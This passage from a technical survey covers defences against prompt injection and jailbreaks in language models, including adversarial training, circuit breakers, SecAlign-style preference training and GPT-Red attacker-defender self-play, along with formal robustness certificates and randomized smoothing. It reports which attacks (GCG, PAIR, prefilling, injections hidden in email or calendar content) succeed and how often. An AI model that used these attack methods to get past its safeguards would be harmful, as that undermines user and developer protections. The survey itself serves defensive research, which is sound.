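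*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google used a wider mix of attacks to harden Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection. The developers generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, then used automated attacks to produce thousands of injections that worked. They paired each injection with a safe reply, which they got from the model by adding a warning to its prompt, and trained on the pairs.

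Old injections in a set of 1,799 prompts succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Attacks optimised afresh against Gemini 2.5 did much better, although their average success rate across three methods and two scenarios fell from 89% to 42%. In a scenario based on calendar entries, one method still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Google had deliberately left the calendar tool out of the training data to test whether the protection would carry over to it. A hardened version matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, but that score doesn't separately measure refusals of harmless requests.

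### Perturbing embeddings and hidden activations

A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. The computation after this step is continuous, so a trainer can attack the embeddings with projected gradient descent. Xhonneux and colleagues moved each embedding a short distance in a direction that made a particular harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to refuse anyway. No user could type such an input, because almost none of the points near an embedding correspond to a token. The model therefore needs to be tested on real prompts to see whether it resists those too.

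The results below are for two versions of the method, CAT and CAPO. CAT uses the loss given earlier. CAPO instead rewards the model for preferring the refusal to the harmful answer more strongly than the original model did, and it needs no separate set of ordinary requests.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
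| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

Each figure is based on 40 requests, so a single request changes it by 2.5 percentage points. Even so, the resistance clearly carried over to GCG, and much less reliably to PAIR. The same fine-tuning without perturbations brought almost no gain. R2D2 required at least 299 times as many passes through the network during training.

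In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove the source of a behaviour instead of blocking one wording. For each harmful request, they searched for bounded changes to the activations at four layers that made the harmful reply most likely, then adjusted the weights so that the model refused despite those changes. They also penalised any drift from the original model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

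The researchers applied this method to Llama-3-8B together with embedding perturbations. The success rate of prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the start of the model's reply, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, and GCG's fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, but its MMLU score dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. Refusal training without perturbations reduced the attack success rates to 13.5% for prefilling and 3.9% for GCG, so the perturbations account for only part of the improvement. The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand.

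### Rerouting harmful representations

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) did not use an attacker during training. They reasoned that a model must pass through certain internal states to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. They trained the model so that those states no longer occur, and generation breaks down or turns into a refusal instead.

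The method needs a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones. Write *h*₀ for the original model's activations on a text and *h* for the new model's. The two losses are

max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)) on harmful text, and ‖*h* − *h*₀‖ on ordinary text.

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations were (3, 4), moving them to (4, −3) would reduce the first loss from 1 to 0. The second loss penalizes changes to the model's other activations. A model that already refuses a harmful request never enters the harmful state, which makes it hard to train this way. Zou and colleagues worked around this by deleting the request and feeding the model only the harmful reply.

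On Llama-3-8B, the average rate of harmful compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack. For prefilling attacks, it fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The score on MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of ten, fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. To limit over-refusal, the ordinary set included harmless requests that sound dangerous, but MT-Bench is a poor check on whether that worked because few of its questions sound dangerous. The developer still has to foresee the harms, though no longer the attacks, because the training can only reroute states that its examples bring about.

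### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

Prompt injection is easier to define than jailbreaking because the right response is to do what the user asked. *SecAlign* (2024) uses this to build training data without human labelling. For example, a user asks for a recipe with the word "omelette" as the data, and an unrelated question about the history of yoga is appended to the data. The good reply gives the recipe, and the bad reply answers the question about yoga. The application also has to mark which text is trusted by putting outside material in its own message type.

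The trainer then uses *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. Let π be the model in training, π₀ the original model and *x* the input with its injection. For any reply *y*, define

gain(*y*) = log π(*y* | *x*) − log π₀(*y* | *x*).

The loss is −log σ(β · [gain(good) − gain(bad)]), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more likely than it was under the original model and the bad reply becomes less likely.

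*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that this recipe made a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, much less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for models that use tools, the share of tasks it completed without any attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. Training had always put the injection at the end, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which was often the user's, and returned empty replies. The researchers then moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the data and used the model's own replies as training examples. Completion rose to 84.5%, above the original model's level for reasons they could only partly explain, and attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. On a different benchmark, GCG attacks aimed at the defended model still succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1%.

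*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer adaptive attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. It attributes part of the weakness to DPO's reference term, π₀(*y* | *x*), the original model's probability of giving reply *y* to the injected input *x*. DPO therefore measures progress relative to a model that already follows the injection. Suppose the original model prefers the bad reply by 100 to 1 when it sees the injection, and the good reply by 100 to 1 when it doesn't. If training brings the new model to even odds on the injected input, DPO with β = 1 gives a loss of about 0.01, so further training barely changes the model. SecPO instead uses the original model's probabilities on the clean input as the reference, and its loss at the same point is about 4.6.

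The team also trained on stronger injections, the best that an automated attacker found in 240 tries. With 800 attempts per AgentDojo task, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Nine benchmarks showed no noticeable loss of usefulness. The defense doesn't cover jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and it depends on the application marking trusted text correctly.

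### Training an attacker and a defender together

A model soon stops learning anything new from a fixed collection of attacks, and OpenAI found that human testers couldn't produce enough varied attacks to train on. The alternative is to train the attacker as well. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a single model for both roles. The model rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers it as the defender. Some requests are harmless but rewritten to look suspicious, and the defender loses points for refusing them. Models that already had safety training became up to 95% less vulnerable to attack.

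Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the game, every reply is safe at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero and that unsafe replies score below zero. Because the defender can refuse everything, its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt drew a reply that scored below zero, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The proof is sound, but real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium, and "safe" here means only that an automated judge approves the reply.

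OpenAI scaled the approach up for its production models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a task, a defender model and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. Let the attacker edit one piece of outside material, such as an email. It tries versions on the defender, reads the results and submits one.
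3. Give the attacker nothing if it changed material that a real attacker could not reach.
4. Run the defender on the task. Reward the attacker if it achieves the goal, and the defender if it resists and finishes the user's task.
5. Update both models.

The defender must finish the task, so it gains nothing by refusing. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks, so OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders.

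OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of injections that imitate the model's own reasoning and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, though the two models differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment on a smaller model is better evidence for the method. In that experiment, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning were more robust than those trained against a fixed one. Training the attacker and defender together can fail if one gets too far ahead, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the attacker a head start.

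### What developers report about their models

Developers publish some results in system cards, the documents released with a new model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported in an August 2026 update that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of injections typed directly into the chat. For injections hidden in outside content, the average failure rate was between 2.94% and 3.77%, depending on the version of the model. GPT-Red generated the direct attacks as well as attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how well the model resists other attackers.

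The number of attempts matters as much as the attacker. The Decoder, a news site, reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be over 99%. Some targets must be much harder than others, so the success rate for many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one.

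Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites much lower figures for Claude Opus 5: no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and, in a broader Gray Swan test, a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat found no comparable figure in Google's or Meta's model cards.

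### Model size and computing power

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied whether increasing a model's size alone makes it more robust. They mostly tested language models adapted to sort text into two classes, because it is then clear whether an attack has succeeded. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights. Without adversarial training, size was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was more vulnerable than another a fiftieth its size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar pattern in chat models, where larger ones took more resources to attack but were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak.

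Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size tested. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

Howe and colleagues then compared how much computation the attacker and defender needed. For each model size on the spam task, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than double the computation. That favours the attacker, but larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and if the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it. In one respect the comparison is unfair to the defender, because the developer trains the model once, while this attacker has to repeat the computation for every message.

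### Unknown attacks and the attacker's costs

As with image classifiers, resistance may not extend to attacks unlike those used in training. In a very simple case, Howe and colleagues trained models against attack text added at the end of a message, then tested them with the text placed earlier. When it came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. GPT-5.6 did better on attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had held back from training, but its resistance there still ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

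Training that doesn't stop every attack is usually defended on the grounds that it makes attacks more expensive. This argument is stronger for training combined with other defences than for training alone. Before hardening, an effective injection against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop. Against the hardened Gemini 2.5, one of the three attack methods stopped working in the calendar scenario. But another reached a 94.6% success rate there with 2,160 queries, half as many as for its best result against Gemini 2.0, so training had not made that attack more expensive. When Google added a written warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt, the same method's success rate fell to 6.2%. With the warning, its success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%.

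Whether training is enough depends partly on how much damage one successful injection could do. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injections much harder, but even after 6,000 failed attempts, he advises against deploying a system where one could do irreversible damage. If those attempts were independent, the success rate of further attempts of the same kind would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method.

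## Certificates computed from a network's weights

Adversarial training leaves open whether a better attack would succeed. A certifier takes the network's weights, an input and a set of allowed perturbations, and computes a lower bound on the network's score over that set. If the bound is on the correct side of the decision boundary, no perturbation in the set can change the label, whether it comes from an existing attack or a future one.

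A network small enough to work out by hand shows how certifiers do this. It has two inputs and computes

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.65.

ReLU, a very common non-linear step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The network answers "cat" when the score is above zero. At the input (0.5, 0.5) the score is 1 − 0 − 0.65 = 0.35, so the answer is "cat". The attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.1, which means that each can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. (In a classifier with many labels, the score is the right label's output minus a rival's, and the certifier repeats the calculation for every rival.)

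### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 and 0 to 0.2.
3. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.05.

The bound is below zero, so the IBP result is inconclusive. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest possible sum, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the largest possible difference, which needs x₁ = 0.6, and no single input gives both. This looseness builds up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final ranges are often too wide to be useful. IBP's advantage is speed, since it takes only about twice as much computation as running the network.

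### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds the score with a linear function of the inputs instead of a fixed number, so that x₁ can partly cancel when it appears in two places. To do this it needs a straight line above each ReLU and another below it. If a ReLU's input *z* ranges from *l* to *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

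The lower line is λ*z*, for any slope λ between 0 and 1. When the whole range is positive, ReLU(*z*) equals *z*, and when the whole range is negative, ReLU(*z*) equals 0, so neither case needs an approximation.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is always positive and the first ReLU drops out. The input to the other one ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so its upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. The score subtracts this ReLU, so an upper line for the ReLU gives a lower bound for the score:

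score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 − 0.65 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.75.

Both coefficients are positive, so the bound is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.75 = 0.05. Since this is above zero, CROWN certifies the input.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure for deeper networks. The certifier works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient in front of it, then substitutes that layer's weights, until only the inputs remain. It then moves each input by ε in the worst direction, as the attacker did with the linear classifier at the start of this report. Each ReLU's lines depend on the range of its input, so CROWN repeats the backward pass for each layer in turn to find these ranges. A later version, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes λ by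 gradient ascent to raise the bound.

### Branch and bound

CROWN's bound is still 0.1 too low. At (0.4, 0.4) the second ReLU outputs 0, while the line above it is at 0.1. A certifier can remove this slack by splitting the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.65, which is at least 0.15.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.65 = 2x₂ − 0.65, which is also at least 0.15.

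Every allowed input falls under one of these cases, and (0.4, 0.4) gives a score of exactly 0.15, so this is the true minimum.

As a function of ε, the IBP bound is 0.35 − 4ε, the CROWN bound is 0.35 − 3ε and the true minimum is 0.35 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify the input up to ε = 0.0875 and CROWN up to about 0.117. Adversarial examples first appear at ε = 0.175, so at ε = 0.15, for example, the network is robust at this input but neither method can certify it.

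A large network can have thousands of ReLUs that a perturbation could switch on or off, and splitting on 50 of them could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. *Branch and bound* avoids most of these. After each split, the certifier computes a quick bound for both halves and divides further only where the bound is still below zero. It can stop as soon as it finds an adversarial example. The leading certifier, α,β-CROWN, works on many of these subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

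### What a certifier can promise

A certifier may report that a property is true, false or undetermined. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the standard definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A certifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. IBP and CROWN are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound on a ReLU network can be both sound and complete, given unlimited time.

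Completeness alone is of little use. Szász and colleagues point out that an ordinary attack is complete in this sense if it answers "robust" whenever it fails to find an adversarial example. It will be right about every robust input but may be wrong about all the others. Soundness is the property that matters for a verifier, because an unsound verifier may issue false certificates, whereas an incomplete one only withholds valid ones.

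In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A set of test problems by Edoardo Manino illustrates why. Each problem converts a logic puzzle, a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, into a ReLU network whose output can meet a certain target only if some assignment satisfies every condition. A certifier that could quickly give an exact answer for every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle and every other problem in the class NP, which no program can do unless P = NP.

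NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out certifying a particular network, even a big one. Four certifiers solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles, which have up to 100 variables. But nobody can promise in advance that a complete certifier will finish in a reasonable time. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), this is why certifiers for large networks are usually incomplete. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may be enormous.

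### Training networks that are easier to certify

Certifiers do badly on networks from ordinary adversarial training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained a seven-layer network that kept 41.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. When they ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten test images, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, it certified none. Ten images is a small sample, but the result was the same in all five settings they tried.

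*Certified training* addresses this by putting the bound into the training loss. It uses IBP to compute a lower bound on the right label's score and an upper bound on each wrong label's score, then applies the usual loss to those bounds, so training minimises an overestimate of the worst-case loss.

Training with CROWN-style bounds has consistently given worse results than training with intervals, even though the bounds are tighter. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. CROWN, for instance, uses whichever lower line fits a ReLU better, so a tiny change to the weights can switch the line and make the bound jump. Mao and colleagues showed that interval training also changes the network so that intervals are accurate on it.

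The small network illustrates this second effect. Put a weight *w* on its second ReLU:

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − *w* · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.65.

For any *w* from 0 to 1, the true minimum is 0.15 and the interval bound is 0.15 − 0.2*w*. Training that raises the interval bound therefore shrinks *w*. At *w* = 0 the bound is exact, but training has removed the ReLU and whatever it contributed on ordinary inputs, without making the network any more robust at this input. Certified training loses clean accuracy largely because of this sort of pruning.

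Current methods reduce the damage by mixing the two kinds of loss:

(1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss.

The mixture is not a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but it doesn't need to be, because a sound certifier checks the finished network. In Melis and colleagues' version, AD-CERT, the adversarial part trains the network to give attacked images the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the unaltered ones. Very small values of α work best. When they lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the certifier can certify, rose at first and then dropped steeply.

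### Limiting how fast the output can change

A different approach avoids most of this computation by using the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. In the ℓ∞ distance, the small network's constant is 2, so a change of 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.2, from 0.35 to 0.15, which is again the true minimum. But finding the exact constant of a large network is as hard as exact verification. Multiplying the layers' constants is easy, but for the small network it gives 4, which lowers the bound on the score to −0.05, the same as the interval bound.

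Some designers build networks whose layers can't increase the distance between two inputs. Each output of such a network can change by no more than the largest change to any pixel. If no pixel changes by more than ε, a label therefore can't change when its score leads the runner-up's by more than 2ε. The developer gets this certificate by running the network once. SortNet, a design of this type, has the highest certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison. At smaller values of ε it falls well behind networks from certified training, so the restriction on its layers evidently has drawbacks.

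### Certified accuracy beside empirical accuracy

The table compares networks from certified training with adversarially trained ones. Konstantin Kaulen prepared the table's contest networks for the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for certifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on that edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A dash means the source gives no figure.

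| Limit | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| | Contest network | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| | Contest network, wider | 85.37% | – | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
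| | Contest network | 57.19% | – | 35.49% |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| | Contest network, wider | 41.89% | – | 28.35% |

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 40%, while the best adversarially trained models are about 75% accurate under AutoAttack and more than 93% accurate on unaltered images. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in network size and the amount of training data. The adversarially trained teacher has the same seven-layer design as the AD-CERT network, and its accuracy under attack is only 6 points higher than the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy, although its accuracy on unaltered images is 20 points higher.

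In return, certified networks leave much less uncertainty about worst-case accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on it, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. For AD-CERT at 8/255, worst-case accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, whatever attacks are invented in future. For a model with 75% accuracy under AutoAttack and no certificates, it could be anywhere from 0% to 75%.

Certified accuracy can also be low because the certifier ran out of time. The wider contest network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. If all the timed-out images were robust, the wider network would be ahead by 74.6% to 72.6%. Allowing more time is not an easy remedy, because the timeouts alone, across six networks and 60,000 images, came to 2,994 runs of 1,000 seconds each,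 or about 35 days of computing.

### The 2026 contest and the largest networks

The VNN-COMP organisers run every certifier on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Thirteen certifiers took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

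The contest also gives a verifier reasons for caution. Eight of the thirteen certifiers, including the winner, lost points for at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample. Many of these penalties were for not writing out a counterexample properly, which is harmless. False proofs are more serious and harder to detect. On 200 problems about small vision transformers, a certifier called ACT reported proofs for all of them, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but it took ten penalties elsewhere, and this benchmark would rarely expose a false proof because its designers had removed nearly all the images on which an attack could fool the network. The organisers generally can't detect a false proof unless a certifier produces a counterexample, and they awarded ACT full marks on this benchmark.

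A better safeguard is for the certifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the contest. Such proofs can be very long, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a way to remove unnecessary steps. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and added 7% to 20% to the certifier's running time.

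According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), certifiers had by then handled networks with up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers. The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, but some let the attacker change only one pixel, while others covered all 150,528 input values. Other networks in the contest had 67 million weights but were easy to verify because they have only two inputs. Difficulty therefore depends less on the number of weights than on how many ReLUs the attacker could switch on or off, which depends on ε, the number of inputs and how the developer trained the network.

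Memory is a separate obstacle. CROWN may need a coefficient for every pair of neuron and input, so for a layer of 100,000 neurons and an ImageNet picture it would have to store 15 billion numbers, or about 60 gigabytes. Standard software keeps these on one processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted methods for training large models to divide the work among several processors. This eases the memory limit but doesn't tighten loose bounds or reduce the number of cases. For bigger classifiers, developers mostly rely on randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and gives certificates that hold with high probability.

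### What one certificate covers

A certificate covers one input, one perturbation set and one property. It doesn't apply to a different photograph, or to changes outside the perturbation set, such as rotating the same photograph if the set doesn't include rotations. Like any test score, a certified accuracy of 40% on a test set can be used to estimate performance on new images of the same kind, but it doesn't guarantee the result for any one of them.

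A developer can partly address this limitation by running the certifier on each incoming image. Suppose an attacker has altered an image by no more than ε, and the certifier proves that the network assigns the same label to every image within ε of the altered version. The original is within that distance, so the attack has not changed its label. The label may still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the original too. This approach is practical with a design such as SortNet, but not when certifying each image takes minutes.

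A certificate can cover much more when a network has only a few inputs. One long-standing set of contest problems covers ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. These networks have five inputs, and the properties cover whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. Three certifiers settled all 186 problems, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. Other contest problems involve checking whether a controller is safe in every state it can reach within set limits. Image certificates remain tied to individual images because a photograph supplies thousands of inputs and nobody can specify the set of all pictures of cats.

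The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers and can behave differently, as Szász and colleagues show. Running the certifier requires the network's weights. A verifier who has them can rerun the certifier instead of trusting the developer's results. Zhong and colleagues' system is for developers who want to prove the result while keeping the weights secret.

### Transformers and language models

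Researchers began certifying text models early. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes methods for recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, and then DeepT, a certifier for transformers. Progress since then has been slow, mainly because of attention, the step in which a transformer computes how much each token should influence another.

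Attention multiplies two lists of numbers that both depend on the input, then applies an exponential. Suppose each list has 64 numbers, as in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the certifier knows only that each number lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Each product then lies between 0.81 and 1.21. The model adds the products and divides by 8, so the result lies between 6.48 and 9.68, and after the exponential the highest possible value is about 25 times the lowest. This widening occurs in a single attention step, and the resulting ranges feed into the next layer.

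The transformers in the 2026 contest had two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and the attacker could change each pixel by only 1/255. Their designers had also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to certify. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsettled. (The designers had removed the easiest cases beforehand.)

Work on an actual language model has tried to certify narrower properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes, sets that record which numbers vary together, to compute certificates for the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2. For changes of up to 0.001, the method certified 47.9% of one type of query about attention in the second layer, compared with 0.2% for CROWN. These certificates cover only what happens inside the first two layers, not the text that the model produces.

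*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) found that interval bounds were 100 to 100,000 times too wide on normally trained recurrent text models with just two layers. When an attacker could swap words for synonyms, the certifier could not certify any inputs, and the models' true robust accuracy could have been anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

Another approach is to certify a small classifier that screens text for a larger system. In the contest's safeNLP problems, an uncertified language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights sorts the lists into two classes, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all of their lists. The task was to prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout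 the box. Certifiers did this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The classifier may still get a new paraphrase of a certified sentence wrong, because its list may fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a list that no sentence produces.

Frontier models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2, and they generate text one token at a time, so a certifier would have to account for every continuation that a perturbation could cause. A certificate also requires exact definitions of the allowed perturbations and of the property to be proved. Nobody has either for jailbreaks, so more computing power alone would not be enough.

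## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks that are too large for the certifiers described so far, because it does not analyze the weights. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. If the vote is lopsided enough, no small change to the input can overturn it. The network that labels the copies, called the *base classifier*, can have any design. The noise, the network and the vote make up the *smoothed classifier*.

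The noise is Gaussian, which means that each pixel value gets its own random change, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

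R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If σ is 0.5 and A gets at least 99% of the votes, the worst case is that the other 1% all goes to one other class. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. A distance of 1.0 can change one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand pixel values by 8/255 each.

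### Why the vote holds

An attacker who moves the input also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The certificate uses only the fact that the base classifier labels 99% of the original cloud as A, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that fits this fact and does worst after the move. That classifier assigns another label to the remaining 1% of the cloud, located where the move increases the density of copies most, at the far edge in the direction of the move. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to the move, 2.33 standard deviations from the original centre, a distance of 1.16.

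Moving the centre 0.5 towards this boundary leaves it 1.33 standard deviations away, and A's share of the vote falls to 91%. After a move of 1.0 the share is 63%, and after 1.16 it is 50%, at which point A can lose. Any other base classifier with the same original vote gives A at least as large a share after the same move. No one can prove a larger radius from the vote alone, because the base classifier might have that flat boundary.

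*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) derives the same formula from the Lipschitz constants in the previous section. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the example, the two labels' values start 4.65 apart and can approach each other by at most 4 per unit of distance, so they can't meet within a distance of less than 4.65/4 ≈ 1.16.

### Counting the votes

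Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as A.
2. Run it on a fresh set of 100,000 copies and count the votes for A.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on pA that has a probability of at most α, usually 0.001, of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, give the rest of the vote to the runner-up and report A with the radius R, which simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

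Even a unanimous vote can't prove that pA is 1, so the number of copies limits the certified radius, however robust the classifier is. If all *n* copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/*n*), because a label with exactly that probability would still win every vote with probability α. For α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.99993 and the largest radius that can be certified is 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the largest radius is 3.2σ, and with a million it is still only about 4.3σ.

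A reported radius may depend more on the number of samples than on the model. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses 200 samples, which limits the radius to about 1.8σ. On one of its datasets, the median radius reached that limit at all three noise levels.

### Removing the noise before classifying

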